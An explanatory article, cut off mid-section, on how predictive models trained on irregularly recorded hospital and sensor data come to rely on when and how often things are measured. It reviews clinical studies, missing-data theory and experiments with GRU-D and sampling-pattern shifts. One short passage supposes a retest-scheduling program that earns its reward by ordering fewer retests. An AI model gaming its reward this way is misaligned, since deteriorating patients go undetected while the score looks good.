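# Observation-process shortcuts: do models trained on irregularly recorded data learn the measurement process?

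## What does it mean for a model to learn the measurement process?

Predictive models often learn from records made for other purposes. A hospital database contains a potassium result because a doctor decided to order the test, and a tax authority's files contain an audit because an official chose that return. A model trained on such records can use the results of the measurements, but it can also use whether, when and how often they were taken. The model has learned the measurement process to the extent that its predictions depend on this second kind of information.

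Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 articles on prediction methods for such data and defined two terms. *Informative presence* means that the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about the patient's health. *Informative observation* means that the timing, frequency or rate of repeated measurements carries information about how the patient's health is changing. In the paper's example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading on file, taken when the pressure was at its highest. Another has none, because the pressure stayed normal and neither patient nor doctor saw a reason to check it. Averaging the readings on file would suggest that these patients have high blood pressure, even though the second patient's lack of readings is itself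 a sign of normal pressure.

### Values, mask and times

The *underlying state* is the condition that the records exist to describe, such as how ill a patient is, whether or not anyone measured it. The *observation process* is whatever determines which quantities enter the record, when, and how often. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, give a small numerical example of a record that keeps the two apart, with two quantities and seven time points:

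| Time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: value | 47 | 49 | – | 40 | – | 43 | 55 |
| A: mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A: time since last value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: value | – | 15 | 14 | – | – | – | 15 |
| B: mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: time since last value (or since the start) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

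The rows of ones and zeros are the *observation mask*. Deleting the recorded values leaves the rest of the table intact, so we can train a *process-only model*, which receives masks, counts or times but no values. *MILM* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large language model. In the first stage of training, the model receives hospital records that give the time and name of every laboratory test and clinical note, without the results or the text. A Boston laboratory study cited by Sisk and colleagues gives reason to expect such a model to work, because the timing of a test predicted death better than its result did.

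Chung and colleagues describe a quantity and its recording as two separate processes. X(t) is the value of the quantity, such as a patient's blood sugar, at time t, and it exists at every moment. N(t) is the number of times the quantity has been recorded by time t. The record contains X only at the times when N increases, and N may depend on X. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, patients who died in hospital had more laboratory measurements and notes within 24 hours than patients who survived.

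### What drives the recording

*Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time* (Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues, 2023) describes the observation process by an intensity λ(t). The probability of an observation in a very short interval dt is λ(t)dt, given everything about the patient, recorded or not. The paper distinguishes four classes of sampling by what λ depends on. The ward examples below are invented.

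| Sampling | λ(t) depends on | On a ward | Missing-data counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed schedule | Nurses take every temperature at 6 and 18 h | None: the schedule leaves no gaps |
| Completely at random | nothing about the patient | A lottery picks today's blood tests | Missing completely at random |
| At random | what the record already holds | A high lactate result at noon triggers a repeat at two | Missing at random |
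| Not at random | something outside the record | A nurse thinks a patient looks grey, orders a test and writes no reason down | Missing not at random |

The last column comes from a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states it compactly, where X denotes all the values, seen and unseen, and M denotes the mask. Values are missing completely at random if P(M | X) = P(M), missing at random if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), where X_obs is the recorded part of X, and missing not at random otherwise. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Seaman, Galati and colleagues found that authors had used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition requires the equation to hold only for the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require it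 to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The stricter sense is the relevant one for a prediction model, because the model will be used on new patients with new patterns of gaps.

The term "at random" is misleading, because it also covers recording that follows a fixed rule, such as a protocol that orders a second lactate test after every high one. Missing at random is, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct inferences. For prediction, the condition affects whether the fact that a test was done adds information. It adds nothing beyond the earlier entries when recording depends only on them, though a model that sees only counts, or that summarises the history badly, may still use the recording pattern as a substitute for those entries. If recording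 depends on the nurse's unwritten impression, the fact that a test was done gives the model information that no other entry contains.

Authors disagree about which of these cases to call "informative". Sisk and colleagues use the word for recording that is not at random. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* applies it to any process that is not completely at random. The wider sense is more useful here because a model can learn a shortcut even when recording doesn't depend on a clinician's hunch. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* gives an example that involves only age: older patients tend to have higher blood pressure and also more measurements, so the number of measurements predicts blood pressure.

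The analogy with missing data also has a limit, because a value is missing when somebody planned to measure it and the record lacks it, and much routine data is collected without a plan. *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data* (Lokku, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a lupus clinic that expected its patients at least every six months, and more often when the disease got worse. In an average six-month window, 39% of patients came more than once, 39% came once and 22% did not come. The visits did not resemble a fixed schedule with gaps at any window width.

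An analyst can only partly tell from the data which class a record belongs to. Lokku and colleagues explain that checking whether anything in the record predicts the visits can distinguish visits completely at random from visits at random. No test separates "at random" from "not at random", because the difference depends on information missing from the record. Visits that a doctor schedules count as at random only if the chart contains all the information the doctor used. That seems optimistic for a busy hospital, so it is safer to assume that some of the recording depends on things nobody wrote down.

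### Two measures of a risk model

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

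Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. The crudest check is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the model is right on average. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters with two models of cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared in 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the other model.

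The 2019 paper adds that average calibration is not worth checking on data from the same source as the training data, because the average prediction will match the event rate anyway. Mismatches between the two appear in new settings.

### Retests on a ward

Take a ward with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are deteriorating. Within six hours the staff retest 80% of the deteriorating patients and 20% of the others. That makes 80 retests among the 100 and 180 among the remaining 900. A model that knows only whether a retest took place, and never sees a result, can then work out two probabilities:

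- with a retest, 80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%
- without a retest, 20 / (20 + 720) ≈ 2.7%

The prior risk was 10%, so knowing only that a patient was retested triples the estimated risk, and knowing that the patient was not retested cuts it by almost three quarters. The rule works well on this ward. Its AUROC is 0.80 (counting ties as half), and its calibration is perfect, since 31% of the retested patients really are deteriorating. Splitting the ward's data at random into training and test sets would give about the same figures on both.

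Now the ward retests everyone. Nobody's health has changed, but the model assigns all 1,000 patients a 31% risk of deterioration. It predicts about 308 deteriorations, but 100 occur, and its AUROC falls to 0.5 because every patient has the same score.

A milder change can make only some of the model's predictions wrong. Suppose a staff shortage halves both retest rates, to 40% and 10%. Retested patients still deteriorate at a rate of 31% (40 of 130), so the model's prediction for them remains correct. Patients without a retest now deteriorate at a rate of 6.9% (60 of 870), but the model still predicts 2.7%. The AUROC drops to 0.65.

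Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally define this kind of change in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. The patients stay the same, and so does how outcomes depend on a patient's full condition and its observation; only the distribution of what gets observed and when changes. They call this clinical presence shift, and outside medicine it can be called *sampling shift*. It produces both standard types of distribution shift, so it fits neither category alone. The distribution of the model's inputs changes (retests go from 26% of patients to 100%), and so does the relation between input and outcome (deterioration among the retested goes from 31% to 10%).

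Installing a model could itself cause a ward to suddenly retest everyone. Sisk and colleagues warn that once a prediction model enters clinical practice, staff become far more likely to record the variables it uses. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) illustrates the same mechanism with synthetic data. A model that exploits gaps in the record performs well only to the extent that the cause of those gaps stays the same where the model is used, and staff who learn which variables matter will stop leaving them out.

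### Signal or shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". This matters more for retests than for metal tokens, because a retest often reflects a competent person's opinion that something is wrong, while a token is unrelated to the patient's health.

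Whether the retest rule is a shortcut depends partly on whether the ward will keep retesting as before, and partly on what the prediction is for. Someone estimating tomorrow's demand for intensive-care beds can use the rule as long as the ward's habits last. But it is unsuitable for a nurse who wants to find patients the staff have overlooked, because the 20 deteriorating patients without a retest all get a predicted risk of 2.7%, the lowest on the ward. This happens even when recording habits are the same as in training, the AUROC is still 0.80 and the calibration is still perfect.

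An *observation-process shortcut* is a learned dependence on the recording pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails when the pattern changes or conflicts with the underlying state. Retesting everyone would change the pattern. For the 20 overlooked patients, the pattern conflicts with their underlying state, and it would do so even if the ward's routine stayed the same.

Sisk and colleagues see informative recording as an opportunity rather than a nuisance when the aim is prediction and not causal estimation, though they acknowledge that the literature is divided. Their case is sound for a model that is used only where it was developed, but weaker on whether the model serves its purpose. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, argue that a model helps clinicians only if it contributes something new, and that a model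 that has learned the most likely next step in a clinician's own sequence of actions contributes nothing new.

### Inputs, labels and rewards

In the ward example, the recording pattern reaches the model through its inputs, but it can also enter through the labels. Suppose the ward's database marks a patient as deteriorating only when a retest shows it. The 20 overlooked patients then count as healthy. A model trained on these labels gives patients without a retest a risk of zero, and because the test set has the same fault, its measured AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Deleting the retest column would not fix this, because anything else that predicts who gets a retest would still help predict the label. When unexamined patients are left out of the data instead of counted as healthy, researchers call the problem selective labels. Forecasting has a similar problem. *Beyond MSE* (2026) explains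 that a test set contains true values only for the times when they were sampled, and those times may depend on the state the model is trying to forecast. The model's errors at unsampled times are not included in its score.

The pattern can affect systems that learn from a reward, a score for each action or answer, if the score depends on what somebody recorded. For example, a program that schedules the ward's retests and is rewarded for a low number of recorded deteriorations can score well by ordering fewer retests. Unlike a model that only predicts, this program can change the observation process that produces its score.

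## How much can be predicted from the recording pattern alone?

At two Boston hospitals, the timing of a laboratory test usually predicted a patient's survival better than the result did. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied all 669,452 patients under 90 who had contact with either hospital in the year to 27 July 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, the study tried to predict which patients the records would show as alive three years later. It included every test with numerical results that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year, except HIV tests, which it excluded for privacy.

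The first experiment used neither the results nor the timing of tests. For each test, a regression model received the patient's age, sex and race, and whether the test appeared in the record. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), the presence of an order was statistically significantly associated with survival, even after a strict correction for testing so many hypotheses. An order was associated with higher odds of death for 211 of these tests, and blood gas tests were among the worst signs. It was associated with lower odds for the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

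With so many patients, a weak association can easily be statistically significant. For example, doctors ordered a white blood cell count for 227,505 patients, of whom 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole cohort. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high for patients with a count as for those without one. But the survival rates imply that a model given only whether a patient had a count would reach an AUROC of about 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the retest rule on the invented ward.

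### Four in the morning

The second experiment compared the timing of tests with their results as predictors. For each patient and test, Agniel and colleagues picked one observation at random from the final year and looked up the previous test of the same type, going back as far as 2001. One model received the result, any flag marking it as high or low, and the previous result if there was one. The other received the hour and day of the week, whether the patient had had the test before and, if so, the timing of the previous test and the number of hours between the two tests. Both models included age, sex and race, and both could fit curves, so they could learn that very low and very high counts are both bad signs.

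Taken alone, the white blood cell result behaves as expected. Three-year survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one. Timing can cancel or reverse that order:

| Normal count, unusual time | Survival | Abnormal count, ordinary time | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
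| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The authors attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. A white blood cell count taken at 4 am may be normal, but someone was worried enough to order it at that hour, possibly because of an examination that isn't otherwise recorded in the data.

Early-morning tests come disproportionately from patients already admitted to hospital. When Agniel and colleagues separated inpatients from everyone else, they found that clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of a test and survival. The hour would therefore add less to a model that already included inpatient status than the table suggests.

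### Why 174 tests and not 272

The study's best-known figure is that timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests (68%). The denominator is smaller than 272 for two reasons. Models using a pair of consecutive tests were possible for only 210 test types, and for 36 of those neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. That leaves 174:

| Best model for the test | Tests | Timing better than result | Result better than timing |
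|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and result together | 127 | 97 | 30 |
| Timing without the result | 21 | 21 | – |
| Result without the timing | 26 | – | 26 |
| Total | 174 | 118 | 56 |

Leaving out the 36 tests is reasonable if the question is which kind of information predicts better when at least one helps. Timing was the better predictor in 56% of all 210 tests. The most common outcome was that both helped, which fits the authors' view that the two are complementary.

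The earlier figure of 118 also depends on having pairs of tests. Agniel and colleagues separately examined which single variable predicted best. With one observation per patient, the best predictor was the result or its flag for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or weekday for 118. With pairs, it was a timing variable for 130 of 210 tests and a result or flag for 68. The interval between tests accounted for 76 of those 130, so much of timing's advantage comes from knowing how soon a doctor wanted to repeat the test.

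There are good reasons not to apply the 68% to modern prediction models. It measures how often timing predicted better, not by how much. Each model used one type of test, while a real one would combine dozens of results with diagnoses and drugs. The authors call their models "overly simplistic" and say they kept them simple on purpose, to isolate the two kinds of information. The data cover one year, 2005–06, and the analysis pooled two hospitals whose routines may have differed. Some laboratory values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test doesn't reflect only how the hospital works.

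For 56 of 70 tests, timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the result did. This counts against the explanation that three-year survival is too distant for a single blood result to predict.

### From illness to records and back

Agniel and colleagues predicted health from the records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) instead asked how much more data sicker patients accumulate. To measure illness without counting records, they used the class that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). The anaesthetist consults the record but also assesses the patient directly. For 10,000 patients in New York, Rusanov and colleagues counted the days in the year before the procedure with at least one laboratory result or medication order.

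After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and admission type, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. For class 3 the ratios were 3.38 and 4.78. The unadjusted averages are closer together, at 9.4 laboratory days for class 4 and 2.9 for class 1. Pregnant women and living organ donors partly explain why the gap is smaller before adjustment. They made up 18% of the sample and were nearly all healthy, but averaged 6.5 laboratory days against 3.4 for everyone else, because prenatal care and donor screening require tests.

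Such patients show why it is risky to infer a person's health from the number of records. Class 4 was under 5% of the sample, and its counts varied enormously from patient to patient, so a person with many records may well be healthy. The count is a much better indicator of health when the model also has information about why people in that group usually get tested.

Rusanov and colleagues worried mainly that including only patients with enough data selects sicker patients. The practice continues. For their mortality task, Chung and colleagues kept only intensive-care stays with at least 64 laboratory measurements in the first 24 hours, and 26% of those stays ended in death. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, selected patients from the same database mainly by age, period and length of stay, and 13.7% died. Other criteria also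 differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Such a threshold also excludes the patients with the fewest measurements, which probably makes the number of measurements look less informative than it is on a real ward.

### What the pattern adds to a full set of values

Pike's study is a useful contrast to the Boston result because its models use many variables. It predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The first model uses mainly the latest values, the second adds their trajectories over time, and the third adds the frequency and timing of measurements. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients and tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same institution. The AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.870 with the trajectories, and then to 0.876 with the recording pattern.

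Pike's main measure was log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Predicting the 13.7% death rate for everyone would give a log loss of about 0.400. Using the latest values lowers it to 0.298, adding trajectories lowers it to 0.284, and adding the recording pattern lowers it to 0.279. The recording pattern therefore accounts for around 5% of the total improvement, a real but small gain.

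This is compatible with the result from Agniel and colleagues, because the two studies measure different quantities. If Y is the outcome, V the values and M the recording pattern, the Boston study compares I(Y; M) with I(Y; V), the information that the pattern and the values each carry about the outcome on their own. Pike's last step estimates I(Y; M | V), the information that the pattern adds once the values are known. If doctors repeat a test because the last result was alarming, M can predict death well on its own but add almost nothing to V. Pike also adds the pattern after the values, so any information they share is counted as coming from the values. Some information about the pattern may even have entered a step earlier, with the trends, since calculating a trend requires at least two readings.

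In *Informative Irregularity as a Diagnostic for Model Robustness* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Krafft and Bauer report the same kind of gain in emergency care. They extracted what they call structural workflow metadata from 3,497 emergency-department stays. Adding it improved AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 4.1% over a "native baseline", and by 8.0% where sampling deviated from the department's routine. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is the share of events that the model flags.

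It is hard to tell how large these gains are. The abstract doesn't specify the predicted outcome or what the baseline included, and 4.1% could be a relative change or a difference in percentage points. A baseline of 0.50 would rise to 0.52 if the change is relative and to 0.54 if it is in percentage points. The abstract also omits the event rate, which is the chance level on this measure. If the baseline lacked basic information such as the urgency of the case on arrival, the metadata might be a proxy for it. The larger gain at irregular moments is more interesting because it matches the 4 am blood count, where the timing reflects somebody's decision, whereas a scheduled measurement gives little information about the patient.

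Krafft and Bauer also describe the metadata as statistically independent of the vital signs, because the average correlation between the top features of each kind was only 0.041. That claim is too strong, since a low correlation does not establish independence. If nurses recheck both very low and very high blood pressures, the correlation between pressure and rechecking can be zero even though the pressure determines whether they recheck. Several vital signs together could also predict the timing even if the correlations between pairs of features are low.

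A gap in the record can be a sign of either good or poor health. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on bloodstream infections, treats gaps as a probable sign of health, since a nurse who finds nothing wrong in a routine check may not record it. Among the 678 trauma patients in *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), however, those with severe trauma more often lacked a record of altered mental status or low blood oxygen, perhaps because staff treating a dying patient had less time to fill in the form.

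The trauma study compared two methods: fitting a separate model for each combination of recorded predictors, and multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values. The separate models had a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.165, against 0.228 for imputation. The study presents this as a sign that the recording pattern carries predictive information. But 21.7% of the patients had severe trauma, and assigning everyone that probability would score 0.170. The separate models barely improve on this and imputation does worse, so the comparison is poor evidence for the value of the pattern. Most of the separate models' advantage came from patients with nothing missing, and adding indicators for the gaps to the imputed data raised its Brier score to 0.299.

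### Available to a model, but not necessarily used

Each of these studies trained models to find out what the recording pattern can predict. A good score shows that the pattern contains predictive information, but not that a model trained on the same records with all their values relies on the pattern. That model may have found the same information in the values or missed the pattern.

Chung and colleagues trained one language model in two stages, first on records without values and then on full records, and trained a second version on full records only. With the values present, the two were almost equally good at predicting death in the MIMIC-IV data, with AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.808. When the researchers deleted every value from the test records, the two-stage model could still predict from times and test names. The version trained only on full records did no better on MIMIC-IV than the same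 language model before any training on hospital records, though it did improve on that starting point on eICU, a database from many US hospitals. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on full records can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict from the recording pattern alone. However, the second version wasn't trained on any records without values, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt it as much as any failure to learn the pattern.

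A milder version of the test avoids most of that problem. At any moment, some samples have gone to the laboratory but their results are not back. In the MIMIC-IV mortality data, about 3% of laboratory measurements and 14% of radiology notes were pending at the time of prediction. Chung and colleagues tested models with and without the information that these items were pending. Including it raised the AUROC for death from 0.795 to 0.803 in the two-stage model, which had one training stage devoted to the recording pattern alone, and from 0.790 to 0.792 in the directly trained model. The first gain is slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, and the second is well within it. For predicting a short stay, including the information made both models slightly worse.

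## How does a trained model come to depend on the recording pattern?

A model can use the recording pattern only if some trace of it reaches the input, and nearly every way of preparing an irregular record leaves one. In the seven-point example from Che and colleagues, quantity A has the recorded values 47, 49, 40, 43 and 55, with gaps at the third and fifth time points. Most neural networks need a number in every position, so whoever prepares the data must fill the gaps, flag them or change the format:

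| Preparation | What the model receives for A | Trace of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with the last value | 47, 49, 49, 40, 40, 43, 55 | Exact repeats |
| Fill gaps with zero | 47, 49, 0, 40, 0, 43, 55 | A value that no real reading has |
| Add the mask | The filled values and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | The pattern itself |
| Add the time since the last value | The filled values and 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 | The length of each gap |
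| List only the readings | Five entries, each with its time | The times and the length of the list |

A model may still be able to detect a gap after it has been filled. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, point out that a network could learn to recognise exact repeats, or values of exactly zero, as filled gaps. A single repeat is weak evidence, since two real readings can be identical. But if a quantity that normally fluctuates stays exactly the same for twelve hours, almost certainly nobody measured it during that time.

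A list of readings has no gaps to fill, but it is longer for patients who are watched more closely. The language model of Chung and colleagues receives a time, a name and a value for each laboratory result or clinical note, so the amount of text roughly measures how much attention the patient got.

### Missingness indicators

Lipton and colleagues traced the practice of adding an indicator for each missing value to a proposal from 1975, but found no earlier work that combined such indicators with recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a record one time step at a time and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. They trained a recurrent network of a type called LSTM, along with two simpler models, to recognise 128 diagnoses in 10,401 stays at a children's intensive-care unit in Los Angeles. The input was hourly values of 13 variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose.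 These are the AUROCs, averaged over the diagnoses:

| Input | Logistic regression | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with the last value | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| Gaps filled with zero | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Last value and indicators | 0.744 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| Zero and indicators | 0.727 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| Indicators only | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.783 |

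The recurrent network given only the indicators did better than any logistic regression that had the values. For some diagnoses, recurrent networks also did better with the indicators alone than with the values alone. The AUROC for end-stage kidney disease was 0.904 with indicators and 0.855 with values, perhaps because dialysis patients have a distinctive routine of tests. But the test set contained only about 25 such patients, so this comparison is noisy.

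Logistic regression gained almost nothing from the missingness indicators. Its score is a weighted sum, so a gap in a variable always adds the same amount θ, the weight of that variable's indicator. Filling every gap with the constant θ/w, where w is the variable's own weight, would have the same effect. In a recurrent network, the effect of a gap can depend on the rest of the record. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a heart rate that is missing for one patient because of a walk and for another because of an emergency.

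The two simpler models did better when gaps were filled with the last recorded value than with zeros, while the recurrent network did slightly better with zeros. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to treat zeros as gaps, and concluded that it may be impossible to hide the recording pattern completely from a powerful model. Their evidence is weak because the difference was 0.007 and they did not check what the network had learned.

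They were also unsure whether this dependence is bad. Doctors read charts in a similar way, using the tests colleagues ordered to infer what those colleagues suspected. But the researchers shared Sisk and colleagues' worry that deploying a model may change the recording patterns its predictions depend on.

### GRU-D

Che and colleagues built the recording pattern into the network. Their model, GRU-D, is based on the gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network that summarizes the record so far in a vector h, called the hidden state. At each time step, *gates* (numbers between 0 and 1) control how much of h the network overwrites.

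GRU-D treats an old reading as less informative than a recent one. If δ is the time since the last reading of a variable, its decay factor is

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

where training determines w and b. The factor lies between 0 and 1, and with a positive w it shrinks as the gap grows. The value that enters the network is then

x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·[γ·x_last + (1 − γ)·x_mean]

where m is the mask. If someone took a reading, m is 1 and the network uses the reading x. If not, m is 0 and the network uses a mixture of the last reading and the variable's average in the training data.

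For example, quantity A has a gap at time 2.2, and its last reading was 40, taken 0.6 time units earlier. Suppose that w = 1 and b = 0, and take the average of A's five recorded values, 46.8, as the mean. Then γ = exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.549, and the imputed value is 0.549 × 40 + 0.451 × 46.8 ≈ 43.1. If the last reading were 3 time units old, γ would be about 0.05 and the imputed value 46.5. So the same last reading produces different inputs depending on how long ago the staff took it. (Che and colleagues standardise each variable first, which changes the units but not the method.)

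The pattern also affects the hidden state. Before each update, GRU-D multiplies h by a second decay factor, which depends on the gaps in all the variables, so the network's memory can fade when nobody has measured anything for a while. Finally, the mask enters the gates directly. The update gate, for instance, is

z = σ(W·x̂ + U·ĥ + V·m + b)

where ĥ is the faded hidden state and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. If V were zero, the mask would have no direct effect on this gate. Training adjusts V in the same way as the weights on the values, by making whatever small changes reduce the prediction error. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a prediction based on a patient's blood pressure from one based on how often a nurse took it.

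On a mortality task from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database, a plain gated network with gaps filled by averages had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the time since the last reading raised this to 0.827, adding the mask instead raised it to 0.837, and adding both raised it to 0.838. GRU-D reached 0.853. The mask seems to have helped more than the time gaps, though scores varied by about 0.01 between cross-validation folds. Letting old readings fade may also give GRU-D better estimates of the missing values, so its further gain doesn't measure how much it relies on the recording pattern.

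An experiment with artificial gaps is more informative about how the dependence arises. Che and colleagues removed values from 378 complete gesture recordings to make four datasets with similar amounts of missing data but different correlations between the missing rate and the label. GRU-D and a network that received the mask and time gaps as extra inputs both improved as the correlation rose. Networks trained on data with gaps filled by averages or last values performed about the same on all four datasets. Lipton and colleagues had suspected that networks could learn from the traces that filled gaps leave in the data. The result counts against a strong version of this suspicion, since it suggests that a network may fail to use those traces, at least with so little training data.

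Che and colleagues conclude that GRU-D uses missing patterns only when they are informative, since it also did well where the correlation was low. But they trained and tested each network at the same correlation, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a pattern that was informative in training becomes misleading.

### The same number of readings in a different pattern

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*. Their benchmark, HAR-C, uses 10,299 recordings of people performing one of six activities, each with six sensor channels and 128 time steps covering 2.56 seconds. The original data are complete, so Kim and colleagues could choose which readings to delete. They always kept 20% of the readings, an average of 25 of the 128 steps per channel, and varied only which readings they kept.

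They first trained networks on recordings with randomly chosen time steps, the same for all six channels, and then tested them on other patterns. Alongside convolutional networks, they tried GRU-D, SeFT (which treats a record as a set of readings) and mTAND (which uses attention). The table shows the percentage of activities that each network identified correctly under five of the eight patterns:

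| Network | Random, as in training | Evenly spaced | Channels at different times | Channels at unequal rates | Readings concentrated late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 79.9 | 81.0 | 68.9 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Large convolutional | 80.7 | 83.9 | 75.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| SeFT | 72.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 66.3 |
| mTAND | 74.3 | 75.7 | 42.1 | 37.4 | 71.0 |
| GRU-D | 81.3 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 46.9 | 72.0 |

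Every network did slightly better with evenly spaced readings and worse with the other changes. The most harmful change depended on the network's design. mTAND lost 32 percentage points when the channels had readings at different times, while SeFT lost about one. GRU-D lost 34 points when the channels had unequal rates, even though it has a special way of handling gaps.

Changing when readings are taken can remove information even if their number stays the same, because 25 readings from the end of a movement reveal less about it than 25 spread over the whole. The missing information probably explains only a minor part of the drop in accuracy, because a convolutional network trained with PRISM, the remedy the same paper proposes, still identified 79.2% of activities when readings were concentrated late and 74.7% when rates were unequal.

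The networks had learned to process one kind of input and did badly on another. All six activities had random patterns in the training data, so the pattern could not help predict the activity, and these losses are not evidence of a shortcut.

### When the pattern predicts the label

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut. They gave each of the six activities its own recording pattern and varied the strength of the association, ρ. At ρ = 1/6 the pattern carries no information about the activity, and at higher values it predicts the activity more reliably. They then tested a convolutional network on recordings where the pattern matched the true activity, was neutral, or belonged to a different activity.

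With ρ = 0.9, accuracy was 94.0% when the recording pattern agreed with the activity, 58.0% when the pattern was neutral and 42.6% when the two conflicted. A network that ignored the pattern would score about the same in all three cases, apart from any difference in how much the patterns reveal, while one that used only the pattern would score 0% in the conflict cases. The trained network therefore used both the recorded values and the pattern, and relied on the pattern enough to get many cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

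The mask-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the network predicts the activity associated with the recording pattern. Kim and colleagues show that this rate rises with ρ. At ρ = 0.9, 57.4% of predictions in the conflict cases were wrong, so the rate was at most 57.4%. It would have been about 11% if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the five other activities.

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem. If 90% of new recordings also had the pattern that belongs to their activity, the network would be right about 89% of the time (0.9 × 94.0 + 0.1 × 42.6), above the 80% that the same kind of network scored with random patterns.

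Kim and colleagues also tried twelve existing methods for making models work in new settings. At ρ = 0.9, these methods scored between 30% and 45% in the conflict cases. None was much better than standard training, and several were worse. In a related test, the association was equally stable in every training environment and reversed only in the new one. Many of these methods look for relationships that hold across training environments, so they don't rule out a shortcut that holds in all those environments.

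Unlike the test with changed patterns, the shortcut experiment has been done only with convolutional networks, so we don't know whether GRU-D or mTAND would follow the pattern more or less often than convolutional networks do.

### Masks and mortality across hospitals

Which of these artificial readings are kept does not depend on anyone's movements, and an association of 0.9 is stronger than one would expect in most real data. Kim and colleagues therefore studied 30,674 intensive-care stays in eICU, a database from many US hospitals. They trained process-only models to predict death in hospital from the masks of 11 variables over the first 24 hours.

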